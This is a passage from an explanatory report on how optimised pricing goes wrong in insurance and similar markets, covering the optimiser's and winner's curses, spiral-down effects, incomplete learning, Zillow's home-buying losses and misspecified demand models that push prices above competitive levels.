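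The third rule had customers respond to the increase in pounds instead of as a percentage, and this changed the best prices a great deal. At her original sensitivity of −3, the £1,000 customer has a 75% chance of renewing after a £100 increase and a 55% chance after a £400 increase. Suppose two other customers start with the same 80% chance of renewing and respond to an increase in pounds as she does, but one pays £500 and the other £2,000. A 20% increase costs them £100 and £400, so their chances are 75% and 55%. A model based on percentages predicts 69% for both, so the insurer raises prices too little on small policies and too much on large ones.

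Miller and Moulder doubt that real customers respond purely to dollars, though they think a weaker version of the effect may exist. They add that insurers rarely have enough price-test data to correct the shape of the curve, so the form an insurer assumes at the start matters a lot.

High accuracy doesn't rule out a serious error of this kind. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, constructed an extreme example to prove it. (Their title uses "winner's curse" for the optimiser's curse. Insurers usually mean something else by it, the tendency to win customers whose costs they have underestimated.)

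Suppose that profit per customer rises steadily from zero to £100 as the price increase grows to 99% of the permitted maximum, then falls sharply to zero at the maximum. The insurer has unlimited data from randomly assigned prices and fits a straight line that starts at zero. The line explains 96% of the variation in profit. But because it never turns down, its highest forecast, £99.50, is at the maximum increase, so the insurer charges the maximum and makes no profit.

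Real profits would seldom collapse so abruptly. Bastani and colleagues needed the sudden drop because their example has only one input. A real model has dozens of inputs, and a simple model with that many will overestimate profit for some combinations of customer and price even if its average error is zero. The optimiser can then select those combinations.

### Gains that do not exist

Analysts often try to guard against the curse with sample splitting. They fit one model to part of the data and use it to choose prices, then fit a second model to the rest and use that to estimate what the prices will earn. This works if the errors are pure noise, because the second model's errors are unrelated to the choice of prices. It doesn't help with the straight line above, because both parts of the data produce the same line and the same £99.50.

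A more flexible model could follow the cliff, but flexible models depend on regularisation, which shrinks uncertain effects towards zero to avoid fitting chance patterns. Bastani and colleagues proved that regularisation can also produce false gains, even with randomised data, sample splitting and a model of the right form.

In a pricing version of their second example, an insurer renews almost everyone at the standard price and gives a few randomly chosen customers a discount. Customers with a poor loyalty score earn the insurer £100 less than average at either price, and the discount doesn't change the profit from any customer once its cost is included. The records include too few discounted customers to determine whether a poor score reduces profit at both prices or only at the standard one, so regularisation splits the £100 equally between the two explanations. The model therefore predicts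 that a customer with a poor score will earn £50 less than average with the discount and £100 less without it.

The insurer gives these customers the discount and expects to gain £50 from each, but the true gain is zero. A model trained on fresh data would very likely repeat the mistake. The error would barely affect the results of accuracy tests, because nearly all the test customers paid the standard price, where the predictions are right. Data from enough discounted customers would eventually correct this error, though not the straight line's, but an insurer with a small price test may never collect enough.

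Bastani and colleagues also ran a simulation about placing refugees in cities where they are likely to find work. As in pricing, a model predicts the outcome of each possible choice for each person, and an optimiser picks the best combination. Two published studies had forecast employment gains of between 22% and 75%. The simulation imitated one of these studies, with 33,000 past refugees assigned at random to 43 locations, but they designed it so that no way of placing people could raise expected employment.

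The models nevertheless forecast gains of around 60% when the researchers used them to place 1,000 new refugees. When the researchers re-estimated the gain with models trained on resampled data, most of the false gain disappeared for one type of model, some of it for another and none of it for a third. The researchers warn against treating the first type as safe, because it had large errors in other versions of the simulation.

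The simulation shows that the original kind of estimate could have looked just as good if refugee matching had produced no gains. The critics don't conclude from this that matching fails. After they shared their criticism, one of the original research teams produced new estimates that don't rely on a predictive model's forecasts, to establish the gains properly.

Many other published gains have the same weakness. Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers in the journal *Management Science*, published between 2015 and 2024, that fitted a model, optimised a decision with it and reported an improvement. In 53 of them, the improvement was a model's estimate, and 35 used exactly the same model to optimise the decision and to estimate the improvement. Revenue management, the field that includes pricing, accounted for 24 of the 53. The most common defence, given in 25 papers, was that the model predicted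 accurately.

They think the danger is greatest with a moderate amount of data. With very little data, the model is visibly unreliable, so nobody trusts it. With a lot, the firm can check the result without a model. In between, the model looks accurate and stable, but a check that doesn't depend on it is too noisy to reveal its errors. An insurer with a price test of 10,000 customers and dozens of risk factors is probably in this position.

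### A wrong forecast and a wrong price

When the insurer charged £1,490 to a customer with a sensitivity of −5, it forecast £143 more than it earned, and it earned £50 less than it could have at a better price. An overstated forecast and a bad pricing decision can each happen without the other.

| Situation | Price charged | Forecast profit | Actual profit | Best possible profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
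| True sensitivity −5, estimate −3 | £1,490 | £307 | £164 | £214 |
| The same, but no price may rise by more than 20% | £1,200 | £240 | £208 | £208 |
| Sensitivity correct at −3, but every renewal probability a tenth too high | £1,490 | £337 | £307 | £307 |
| True sensitivity −3, estimate −5 | £1,264 | £214 | £267 | £307 |

In the second and third rows, the forecast is too high but the price is still the best one available. The 20% limit would stop the insurer at £1,200 whichever sensitivity it assumed. An error that raises every renewal probability by the same proportion scales expected profit at every price by that proportion, so the most profitable price stays the same.

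The last row shows the reverse. The insurer earns £53 more than it forecast, so its managers would probably be pleased with the model. But the price is £226 too low, which costs the insurer £40 per customer, and comparing profit with the forecast would never reveal this.

An insurer needs an accurate forecast to set budgets and to decide whether optimisation is worth its cost, but to set a price it only needs to know which price is best. In the example of the ten pricing rules, the forecast is £150,000 too high, but the insurer loses no money by its choice because every rule earns £2m.

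An overstated forecast can lead to a bad decision when the insurer compares it with a figure it knows more precisely. Suppose its current pricing rule reliably earns £2.1m a year. There is about an 82% chance that at least one of the ten new rules will appear to beat this, because only one forecast needs to be more than £100,000 too high. The insurer would then switch to a rule that earns £100,000 less.

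Ito and Fujimaki (2016), in *Optimization Beyond Prediction*, observed both failures separately in a simulated shop. They showed that when the model has the right form,

actual profit ≤ best possible profit ≤ average forecast profit

The decision loss is the difference between the true profit at the best prices and the true profit at the chosen prices. The forecast profit at the chosen prices is, on average, higher than both, because the forecast for the best prices is right on average and the optimiser always finds prices with a forecast at least that high.

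Their shop sold up to 50 products at five possible prices each, and each product's sales depended on the prices of all the others. They estimated these relationships from 1,000 observations with about 20% noise. With 50 products, the forecast profit was more than 15% too high, but the actual profit stayed close to the best possible. The overstatement grew roughly in proportion to the number of products and shrank as they added data. The chosen prices probably performed well because the model had the right form and the training data covered all five prices, so the optimiser never chose prices outside the data.

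Ito and Fujimaki then applied the method to 50 beers at a Tokyo supermarket, using about three years of real sales. A standard regression predicted that the optimised prices would raise gross profit by 33.2%. They estimated from their simulations that this involved an overstatement of roughly 35%. If so, the new prices could have reduced profit. A simpler model, in which each beer's sales depended on only a few other prices, predicted a gain of 19.1%, or 8.2% after a similar correction. These corrections are rough because the true demand for beer was unknown, unlike in the simulations. The supermarket's managers had also chosen the past prices rather than setting them at random, so the real errors may have been larger.

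## What repeated optimisation does to the data and the customers

An insurer that optimises its prices this year will usually do so again next year, using a demand model fitted to newer records. Its earlier prices will have shaped those records, because they determined which price change each customer saw and which customers left.

A hypothetical insurer has two groups of 1,000 customers, stayers and shoppers. Each customer pays £1,000, has a risk cost of £850 and has an 80% chance of renewing if the price stays the same. The stayers have a price sensitivity of −1 and the shoppers −5. The insurer knows this, so it raises the stayers' price by 20% and cuts the shoppers' price by 10%. About 77% of the stayers and 87% of the shoppers then renew.

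### Training on optimised prices

Everyone within a group received the same price change, so the new records can't show how either group responds to price. If 80% of stayers would renew at the old price and their sensitivity is −1, 77% renew after the increase. But 77% would also renew if the figures were 90% and −5. Data on more stayers given the same increase would only make the 77% estimate more precise. Records from before the optimisation might help, but Miller and Moulder warn that customers' behaviour may have changed since then.

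A model that assumes one sensitivity for everyone still produces an estimate, by comparing stayers with shoppers. Here the estimate is −2.3, although the true average is −3. The price changes run from −10% to +20%, and the insurer has only stayers in the two-thirds of that range above last year's price. Their weak response therefore counts twice as much as the shoppers' strong one.

Miller and Moulder tested this on their 100,000 simulated customers. They optimised prices using the true sensitivities, then trained a simple model on the resulting renewals and optimised again. The same model had estimated the average sensitivity correctly when trained on random prices, and the table compares the two cases.

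| Prices chosen using | Average sensitivity | Profit at $68m risk volume |
|---|---|---|
| The same percentage change for everyone | not needed | $11.96m |
| Simple model trained on optimised prices | −1.84 | $11.96m |
| Simple model trained on random prices | −3.00 | $12.84m |
| True sensitivities | −3.00 | $14.25m |

The first optimisation had given larger price increases to customers who were very likely to renew. Some of them left because of the increase, but the model attributed part of this to lower loyalty, so it underestimated the effect of price.

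The insurer gained nothing from the model trained on optimised prices. It also kept only $66m of risk volume when it aimed for $68m, because the model underestimated how many customers would leave at the higher prices. (The table corrects for this by adjusting the target.) This underestimate also pushed more customers to the price limits, so prices varied more between customers with no benefit to the insurer.

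A better model can avoid the problem. When Miller and Moulder let price sensitivity vary with every relevant customer characteristic, optimisation worked well even with the optimised data. But their model included every characteristic that mattered, and the simulated customers behaved as its formula assumed. They think a real insurer would find it hard to correct for every bias in its past prices. They also retrained the model only once, so they didn't test whether the error would grow over several rounds.

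### Who is left after five years

Optimised prices also change who the customers are. Suppose the insurer in the example keeps its two prices for five years, attracts no new customers, and sees the same share of each group renew every year.

| Renewal | Stayers left | Shoppers left | Profit with two prices | Profit if everyone paid £1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 766 | 868 | £312,000 | £240,000 |
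| Third | 450 | 655 | £190,000 | £154,000 |
| Fifth | 264 | 494 | £117,000 | £98,000 |

The advantage of charging two prices falls from 30% to 19%. The insurer is gradually losing stayers, who produce most of its profit. It makes £350 a year from each stayer and £50 from each shopper. It still earns more every year than it would with a single price, and it has more customers at the end. But their average sensitivity has moved from −3 to −3.6, so an average measured in the first year would be out of date. If the insurer raised the stayers' price again each year, a practice known as price walking, they would leave faster.

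Miller and Moulder ran a similar five-year simulation with their larger portfolio. Optimised prices earned 19% more than uniform pricing in the first year but only 10% more in the fifth. They note that new business would partly offset the change in customers.

These results assume that the insurer knows every customer's sensitivity. When it used estimates with an accuracy of 0.5, the advantage shrank faster and the insurer steadily lost customers compared with uniform pricing. Miller and Moulder also let each customer's true sensitivity change every quarter while the estimates stayed the same. The insurer then earned more than under uniform pricing in the earlier years, but by the fifth year that advantage had gone and retention was 7% lower.

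An insurer might not notice this at first. In a separate three-year optimisation with inaccurate sensitivities, the shortfall in risk volume grew steadily, while the shortfall in profit accelerated after the first year. When a customer leaves unexpectedly in the first year, the insurer also loses the profit it had forecast from that customer for the second and third.

### The spiral-down effect

Updating a model with new data can make its decisions steadily worse. Airlines, for example, sell the same seats at different fares and hold some back for customers who will pay more. The number held back is called the protection level. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) studies how wrong assumptions about customers can make protection levels, full-fare sales and revenue fall over time.

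Eijken (2009), in a thesis also called *The Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, gives a numerical example. A plane has 60 seats, and 50 customers want to fly on each flight. The full fare is 400 and the discount fare is 100. Every customer would pay 400 but will take a discount seat if one is available.

The airline uses Littlewood's rule, a standard formula under which it holds a seat back while the chance of selling it at full fare is above 25% (100 ÷ 400). In practice, it holds back enough seats to cover full-fare sales on three-quarters of its past flights.

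| Flight | Seats held back | Full-fare sales | Discount sales | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50 | 0 | 20,000 |
| 2–4 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 17,000 |
| 5–16 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 14,000 |
| 17–64 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 11,000 |
| 65–256 | 20 | 10 | 40 | 8,000 |
| 257 onwards | 10 or none | 0 | 50 | 5,000 |

On the first flight the airline offers no discounts and sells 50 seats at full fare. It concludes that full-fare demand is 50 and releases the other ten seats at a discount. Ten customers who would have paid full fare buy them, so the airline records full-fare sales of 40. Once three-quarters of its recorded sales figures are 40, it releases another ten seats. Revenue eventually falls by 75%, although the customers have not changed.

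The decline is slow because the airline gives its oldest flights as much weight as its newest. If it used only the latest flight, revenue would reach its lowest point on the sixth flight. The spiral also depends on empty seats. If there were 70 customers instead of 50, and the airline counted the people it turned away, the protection level would rise.

Repeatedly updating a wrong model can be worse than leaving it alone. Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004) simulated a plane with 100 seats for which the best protection level was 95, but the airline's model recommended 70. When the airline kept adjusting the level using its own sales data, it ended up at the worst possible level.

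In practice, someone would probably step in to stop the spiral. *Censored Data Forecasting* (2024) describes a similar spiral in stock control, where a shop that runs out of a product underestimates demand and orders too little next time. The paper calls the full spiral unrealistic because any manager would correct the forecasts. The underlying flaw remains, though, and *Revenue Optimization with Price-Sensitive and Interdependent Demand* (2025) still gives the spiral as a reason to replace the classical airline models.

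For an insurer, the error could push prices up instead of down. Miller and Moulder's simple model underestimated price sensitivity after one round of optimisation, which would encourage larger price increases in the next round.

### A wrong price that the data confirm

The airline can at least see its revenue fall. But a seller can also settle on a wrong price at which its forecasts are exactly right. Economists call this incomplete learning.

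*Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010; published in *Management Science* in 2012) analyses a simple case in which a seller quotes a price to one customer at a time and knows that one of two demand curves is correct, but not which. After each sale or refusal, the seller updates the probability of each curve, then quotes the next customer the price with the highest expected profit. The table restates one of the paper's examples in pounds of margin.

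| Margin | Chance of a sale, sensitive customers | Expected profit | Chance of a sale, less sensitive customers | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £78 | 70% | £54 | 57% | £44 |
| £100 | 50% | £50 | 50% | £50 |
| £133 | 20% | £27 | 40% | £53 |

The best margin is £78 if customers are sensitive and £133 if they are not. The two curves cross at £100, where both predict that half of customers will buy.

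If the seller believes there is a two-thirds chance that customers are less sensitive, the margin with the highest expected profit is exactly £100. The seller charges £100 and expects half its customers to buy, and half do. Both curves predicted this, so comparing forecast sales with actual sales gives the seller no reason to change its belief or its price. It will go on charging £100 for ever, although this is wrong under either curve and costs it 6% or 8% of the available profit.

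A seller can end up with that belief without starting there. Suppose it begins by thinking the two curves equally likely. Harrison and colleagues proved that, when both curves are straight lines, its belief that customers are less sensitive can approach two-thirds but never cross it. If customers are less sensitive, the belief always ends at two-thirds. If they are more sensitive, it ends at two-thirds half the time and otherwise falls to zero, which is correct. This follows because updating by the rules of probability keeps the average belief at 50%. Overall, the seller gets stuck at two-thirds three times out of four.

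This doesn't happen with every pair of curves. In an example with two logistic curves, the best price jumped past the crossing point as the seller's belief changed, and the seller quickly learned which curve was right. But in Harrison and colleagues' numerical experiments, examples in which the seller could get stuck were the norm.

### Varying prices on purpose

The remedy is to charge some prices that don't look best at the time. In the example with two straight lines, a seller that never did so lost the expected profit from about 27 of its first 500 customers, and the loss kept growing. If it kept its margin at least £5 from £100, its total loss levelled off at the profit from about 40 customers. If it stayed at least £20 away, the loss levelled off at about seven, because it learned sooner which curve was right. If it charged a £50 margin only when its belief came close to two-thirds,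 it lost the profit from about four customers over 2,000 quotes.

These costs are low partly because the seller has only two curves to choose between. *Dynamic Pricing with an Unknown Demand Model* (Keskin and Zeevi, 2014) studies a seller that knows demand is a straight line but must estimate its height and slope. If the seller always charges the price that looks best, it can get stuck at the wrong price and lose a constant share of revenue. Testing other prices on a constant share of customers also loses a constant share of revenue, because the seller keeps testing long after it has learned enough.

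They proved that no method can guarantee a total loss that grows more slowly than the square root of the number of customers, and that well-designed testing comes close to this limit. A hundred times as many customers would then mean only about ten times the loss. One way to achieve this is to test less often as data accumulate, for example on 200 of the first 10,000 customers but only 2,000 of the first million. Another is to keep each price a minimum distance from the average of past prices and shrink that distance over time. *Bayesian Dithering for Learning* (Huh, Kim and Lin, 2019) proposes a related method, dithering, which adds random variation to the price that currently looks best.

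An insurer that has optimised successfully may find further learning more expensive. Bu, Simchi-Levi and Xu (2019), in *Online Pricing with Offline Data*, showed that existing records do more to reduce the cost of learning when past prices varied widely, and when the average past price was far from the best one. A seller has to move away from the prices it has already tried to learn something new, and if those prices were nearly right, moving away loses money. Optimisation tends to produce the less helpful kind of records, in which similar customers all pay similar prices close to the best.

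*Optimizing Revenue Maximization and Demand Learning in Airline Revenue Management* (Gatti Pinheiro, Defoin-Platel and Regin, 2022) simulated the trade-off between earning revenue and learning about demand for an airline with ten fares and very few bookings. The airline re-estimated price sensitivity every day from its last 22 days of sales. On a scale where random fares score 0% and perfect knowledge of customers scores 100%, choosing the fare that looked best scored 71%. Adding a reward for fares that would improve the estimate raised the score to 78%. Raising the reward too far reduced revenue, because the airline gave up too much revenue to test fares.

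Because that airline discards old records, it can never stop testing. An insurer is in a similar position because its customers and competitors change. Keskin and Zeevi's advice to test less and less assumes that the demand curve stays the same, so an insurer would probably do better to keep testing at a low, steady rate. The earlier test at £900 and £1,100 reduced profit from the customers in it by 4.5%, so running such a test on 2% of similar customers every year would cost about 0.1% of the insurer's profit.

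## How competitors turn pricing errors into losses or higher prices

Customers compare quotes, so even if an insurer measures its customers' behaviour carefully, the cost of its pricing errors depends on the errors its rivals make. If the errors are independent, customers tend to pick the insurer that has most underestimated the cost of insuring them, and insurers lose money. If insurers' prices move together and their models leave this out, prices can settle above the competitive level.

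### The cheapest of four quotes

Insurers call the first problem the winner's curse. It resembles the optimiser's curse, except that here the customer does the selecting.

In *Winner's Curse*, a presentation to Irish actuaries, Andrew Smith uses the example of Róisín, who asks four insurers for car insurance quotes and takes the cheapest. One of them, Amber, estimates that she will cost €500, including claims, expenses, taxes and the cost of capital. Each insurer's estimate has a standard error of €42, and the errors are independent.

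The €42 measures how far an insurer's estimate may be from Róisín's true average cost. This error varies between insurers because they have different data and models. The €42 does not cover the uncertainty about whether she will crash. Smith gives her a 25% chance of a claim, with an average cost of €2,000. That uncertainty is the same whichever insurer covers her, so it doesn't affect who wins her business.

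Suppose all four quote exactly what they think she will cost. Amber overestimates her cost half the time, but it can win with an overestimate only if the other three have overestimated by more. The chance of that is 1/16 × 1/4, or 1 in 64. Amber wins a quarter of its quotes overall, so when it wins, it has underestimated the cost 15 times out of 16.

The lowest of four estimates is on average 1.03 standard errors, or €43.20 here, below the true cost. Amber wins one quote in four, so it loses an average of €10.80 per quote. To break even, all four insurers would have to add €43.20 to their prices. If they each added only €10.80, they would recover just €2.70 per quote, because each would still win only a quarter of its quotes.

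| Amber adds | Each rival adds | Amber's expected profit per quote |
|---|---|---|
| €0 | €0 | −€10.80 |
| €10.80 | €10.80 | −€8.10 |
| €10.80 | €0 | −€7.20 |
| €43.20 | €43.20 | €0 |
| €63.30 | €0 | −€0.44 |
| €120.50 | €0 | less than 1 cent |
| €63.30 | €63.30 | €5.02 |

The third and fifth rows follow from Smith's assumptions, and he gives the figures behind the others. If Amber's rivals ignore the winner's curse and keep quoting their estimated cost, Amber's best option is to add €120.50. Even with that markup, it wins only about one quote in 800 and makes almost nothing from Róisín.

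If the rivals copy Amber's €120.50 loading, Amber can earn more by cutting its own to €72.40. If they copy that, its best loading is €62.00, and repeating the process brings the loadings to €63.30. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of prices at which no firm can gain by changing its own price alone. Each insurer earns €20.06 per policy sold. If Róisín's true cost is €500, she pays about €520 on average, compared with €457 when every insurer quotes its estimated cost.

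An insurer can't simply add €63.30 to its prices, because the equilibrium assumes that all four insurers know each other's loadings. An insurer that added €63.30 while the others added nothing would still lose money. The equilibrium also assumes that their errors are independent. Insurers that buy the same data or hire the same consultants will share some of their errors. A shared error doesn't affect who wins, so the winner's curse depends only on the part of the error that differs between insurers.

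Better data reduce the winner's curse, but some of the benefit goes to competitors. When Andrew Smith merged two of the four insurers and let them pool their estimates, the merged firm's standard error fell to about €30. Róisín paid more, and all three remaining insurers made more profit. The two that had not merged gained more than the merged firm.

### Why a profit margin may not produce a profit

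Justin Smith (2024), in *Insurance Ratemaking and Auction Theory*, reaches a similar conclusion for business insurance, where insurers often price each client individually. He treats the sale as an auction in which each insurer submits one sealed quote and the lowest wins. Actuaries usually add a fixed profit allowance to their cost estimate. Smith shows that if they ignore the auction when doing this, the insurer can earn less than that allowance.

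In his example, two insurers quote for a firm's workers' compensation cover. Each underwriter arrives at a rate between $1.50 and $2.50 per $100 of payroll, with every value equally likely. The true cost is the average of the two rates, but neither insurer sees the other's. The true cost averages $2.00, while the lower of the two rates averages about $1.83. If both insurers added 5% for profit, the winning quote would average about $1.93, and the winner would lose an average of 7 or 8 cents per $100 of payroll.

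Both examples are theoretical, and there is little direct evidence of how large the effect is in insurance. An actuary writing in the Actuaries Institute's *The Winner's Curse* concluded from experience that the effect was a material problem in group insurance, and that results would tend to be worse than expected when competition was strong.

### Price sensitivity depends on rivals

Andrew Smith also argues that the elasticity of demand is a consequence of competitors' pricing models, not an attribute of the policyholder. This conclusion affects every demand model discussed so far.

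Suppose Róisín's true cost is €500 and Amber's three rivals quote their estimates of it. At a price of €500, Amber has a 12.5% chance of winning, because all three rivals must quote more. At €520, its chance falls to 3.2%. Suppose the rivals then improve their models and halve their standard errors to €21. Amber's chance at €500 is still 12.5%, but at €520 it is only 0.5%. Róisín still takes the cheapest quote, but Amber would now have to model her as much more sensitive to price.

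Smith's claim fits price comparison websites better than renewals, because some renewing customers never ask for another quote and so are insensitive to price whatever rivals charge. But even a well-run random price test only measures how customers respond given rivals' prices at the time. If a rival changes its model the following month, the estimate may be wrong even if customers haven't changed.

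### Zillow's home-buying business

The winner's curse also affects buyers, who tend to win the items they have overvalued. Zillow, an American property website, began buying homes in 2018. It used a valuation algorithm to help make quick cash offers, then renovated the homes and resold them. In November 2021 it announced that it would close the business (Zillow, 2021). It had just written down the value of its homes by $304m because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. Its home-buying division lost $881m before tax that year (Zillow, 2022).

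Full Stack Economics' *How Zillow's homebuying scheme lost $881 million* attributes the loss to adverse selection. Owners usually know about faults in their homes that an algorithm can't see, so those whose homes Zillow had overvalued were the most likely to accept its offers. Unlike in Róisín's case, the seller knows more than the buyer, but in both cases costly errors are more common among the deals a firm completes than among the offers it makes.

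Only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked for an offer accepted one, so the effect could have been large. If the valuations had a standard error of 4% and sellers cared only about how generous the offer was, the homes whose sellers accepted would have been overvalued by about 7% on average. In practice many sellers accepted for convenience, which would weaken the effect.

Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020), in *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?*, found signs of adverse selection across the companies that buy homes this way. These companies earned their lowest returns on homes that were hard to value, and they bought none from the quarter that were hardest to value. They paid 3.6% less than other buyers for similar homes, a discount sellers accepted in return for a fast sale.

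In a 2022 revision, Buchak and colleagues also explain why 2021 might have been especially bad. When ordinary sales are quick, owners have little reason to accept a discount for speed, so those who still sell to the company are mostly those whose homes it has overvalued. In a simulated market where homes typically sold in about 30 days, roughly 80% of the homes the company bought after judging them good were actually low quality. By June 2021, homes were going under contract in less than 30 days in 67% of American metropolitan areas, up from 5% a year earlier. Zillow was buying more homes at the time, although their model implied it should have been buying fewer.

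Zillow's managers instead blamed forecasting errors. Chief executive Rich Barton, quoted in Fortune (2021), said the business depended on predicting what homes would sell for three to six months later. On the Zillow earnings call (2021), managers reported that the return per home had swung from a gain of 5.76% in the second quarter to an expected loss of 5% to 7% in the fourth. They had planned to stay within two points of breaking even. Their forecasts had first lagged behind a rapid rise in house prices, then underestimated how much the rise would slow.

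The swing from gain to loss fits the managers' explanation, a market-wide forecasting error, better than it fits selection by sellers. A steady selection effect would have reduced returns in every quarter, including the one in which Zillow made nearly 6%. Selection could have worsened during the year, as Buchak and colleagues suggest, but a forecasting error explains both the unexpected gain and the unexpected loss. When the forecast is too high, the company overpays even for an average home, without any selection by sellers.

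Opendoor, Zillow's larger competitor, also made a large loss a year later. *One Year Later* (2022) compares Opendoor's $928m loss in the third quarter of 2022 with the $422m Zillow's division lost in the same quarter of 2021. Opendoor had sold more than twice as many homes, and the two companies' write-downs per home in stock were nearly identical. This also suggests that both companies struggled to forecast the market, although adverse selection could have hurt both too.

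Some of the overpayment may have been deliberate. Investors suing Zillow allege that managers raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7% to catch up with competitors, and that purchases then more than doubled in a single quarter. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington describes these allegations in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2024), an order allowing the investors to sue as a group, but it has not ruled on whether they are true. A judge has scheduled the trial for September 2027, according to Law360's page on *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*. If the investors are right, a volume target caused part of the loss, in addition to any errors by the algorithm.

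The winner's curse therefore probably contributed to Zillow's losses but seems unlikely to be the main cause. Zillow could have measured its effect by tracking the homes whose owners refused its offers. If those homes later sold for more, relative to Zillow's valuations, than the homes it bought, then selection contributed to the losses, whereas an equal shortfall in both groups would mean the market forecast was wrong.

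### Demand models that leave out competitors

Zillow's rivals and sellers turned its errors into losses. But competing firms can also profit from an error they share. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) studies firms that each fit a demand curve to their own past prices and sales, as if they had no competitors, and then charge the price that looks most profitable.

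Their main numerical example has two firms. Restated in pounds, each firm's sales are

sales = 100 − own price + half the rival's price

plus random variation, and costs are zero. The competitive price, at which neither firm can gain by changing its own price, is £66.67. If the firms colluded, they would both charge £100, the monopoly price, and each would take £5,000 in revenue instead of £4,444.

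Neither firm's model includes its rival's price. Each firm fits a straight line, sales = α + β × own price, and charges −α ÷ 2β, the price with the highest revenue on that line. The line depends on how the two firms' past prices moved relative to each other. In each row of the table, both firms' past prices average £66.67.

| When the firm raised its price by £1, its rival's price rose by | Fitted line | Price that looks best |
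|---|---|---|
| nothing on average | 133.33 − 1.00 × price | £66.67 |
| 50p on average | 116.67 − 0.75 × price | £77.78 |
| £1 | 100 − 0.50 × price | £100 |

A firm that raises its price by £1 loses one sale if its rival does nothing. If the rival has always raised its own price by £1 at the same time, the firm has kept half of that sale, so its records show a loss of only half a sale. The firm concludes that its customers are less sensitive to price than they are. The rival's price is a confounder, like the drivers' age in the earlier examples, and it is missing from the model.

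This would not matter if firms' prices moved independently. In Baek and colleagues' setup they do at first, because each firm charges random prices around some average without regard to the other. The prices become connected later.

Suppose both firms start with random prices around £50. Because these prices are independent, each firm correctly estimates how sensitive its customers are to its price. The best price looks to be £62.50, and both firms move to about that level at roughly the same time. Their records now contain a period when both prices were low and a period when both were high, so the prices are correlated. Customers therefore look less price-sensitive in each firm's next estimate, and both firms raise their prices again, which strengthens the correlation.

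Baek and colleagues proved that this movement sustains itself. While a firm's rivals are charging more than their past averages, their rising prices keep adding to its sales, so no firm can be the first to drop back below its own past average. The firms never communicate or punish each other for cutting prices.

How far prices rise depends on where they started. If the firms start from the same average price, with very little random variation, and continue for long enough, there are two outcomes:

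- If they start below £66.67 or above £100, prices end at the monopoly price of £100.
- If they start anywhere in between, prices stay where they started. The correlation grows until the price the firms already charge looks best to them.

Firms that start at £50 therefore end up charging more than firms that start at £80.

The starting prices can differ, but the proof requires every firm to start below its best response to its rivals' average price, or every firm to start above it. Averages of £50 and £55 meet this condition because the best responses are both higher, at £63.75 and £62.50. Averages of £50 and £80 don't, because the first firm would want to raise its price and the second to cut it. With two firms, at least a quarter of possible pairs of starting prices meet the condition. If firms choose their starting prices within a common band, as competitors watching the same market might,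 the chance of meeting it is also at least a quarter for any number of firms. In the example above, the chance is at least 37.5% for two firms and would be at least 42% for ten similar firms.

These are long-run results, but simulations of limited length gave similar ones. In one set of 2,500 runs, two firms started at £66, just below the competitive price. About a quarter ended near the competitive price, and the rest close to the monopoly price.

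Baek and colleagues also simulated the Boston rental market, with 801 representative homes, renters with different tastes, and a more realistic demand curve. They treated each home as a separate firm and assumed that actual rents were competitive. Monopoly rents would have been about a quarter higher. Rents rose above the competitive level from most of the starting points they tried, and most of the increase came within the first 50 rounds of pricing. The increase was smallest when rents started near the competitive level. The simulation shows that this way of setting prices could raise rents in a realistic market. It can't show whether Boston's landlords already charge more than competitive rents, because Baek and colleagues assumed that they don't.

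The same error could easily occur in insurance. When repair costs rise, all motor insurers tend to raise premiums in the same year. Few customers leave, since the alternatives also cost more. An insurer whose demand model includes its own price change but not its rivals' would conclude that customers tolerate increases well, and might then raise prices by more than its costs justify. Verschuren's Dutch study guards against this by including six competitors' premiums, but not every insurer has such data.

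Random price tests also help here, because they add price changes unrelated to what rivals do. In the simulations, more random variation at the start brought prices closer to the competitive level. Baek and colleagues also cite two other 2026 papers in which firms that kept varying their prices independently ended up at the competitive price.

Firms have mixed incentives to correct the error. If both firms in the example charge £100 and one works out its true demand, it can cut its price to £75 and raise its revenue from £5,000 to £5,625. If the other firm then corrects its model too, prices fall to £66.67 and both earn less than they did when both models were wrong. A firm that compares its profit with last year's might conclude that its better model had failed.

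### Algorithms that learn to collude

Earlier research on collusion between algorithms mostly studied a different mechanism. As Baek and colleagues describe it, Calvano and co-authors showed in 2020 that programs using Q-learning, a trial-and-error method of learning which actions bring the most reward over time, could keep prices above the competitive level. The programs learned to punish a competitor that cut its price and then return to high prices. This requires long training, and the result depends heavily on settings such as how often the programs experiment. Other learning methods provably reach competitive prices. Simple demand models are more worrying in one respect, because many firms already use them and they can keep prices high without being able to threaten or retaliate. Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt showed in 2015 that firms using such models could get stuck above, at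 or below the competitive price. The 2026 paper explains which outcome to expect from ordinary starting conditions.

Competition law deals more easily with shared software than with separate models that make the same mistake. The main American statute, the Sherman Act, prohibits agreements that restrain trade, so high prices alone don't break it. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, alleging that landlords shared private data through its rent-setting software. But in *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software, because the licences did not in themselves restrain competition between the hotels. A California law in force since January 2026 prohibits using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and prohibits coercing a firm to adopt the price the algorithm recommends.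 The firms in Baek and colleagues' model can end up charging the monopoly price, but they would probably not break either law, because each uses only its own records and its own model, and none of them agrees to anything.

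## When the profit comes from customers who do not switch

An insurer can measure price sensitivity correctly, allow for its rivals' prices and still harm many of its customers. The problem is then the objective, because profit is highest when the people least likely to leave pay the most. A more accurate demand model helps the insurer find them. Thomas (2012) used the term "non-risk price discrimination" for price differences unrelated to customers' risk.

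### How price walking arises

Price walking can arise without any manager ordering it. Suppose an insurer has 100 customers who each pay £1,000 and have a risk cost of £850. Its demand model predicts renewals from the change in price since last year. In the model, 80% of customers renew if the price stays the same, and price sensitivity is −3. The insurer maximises one year's profit at a time and never raises a price by more than 10%.

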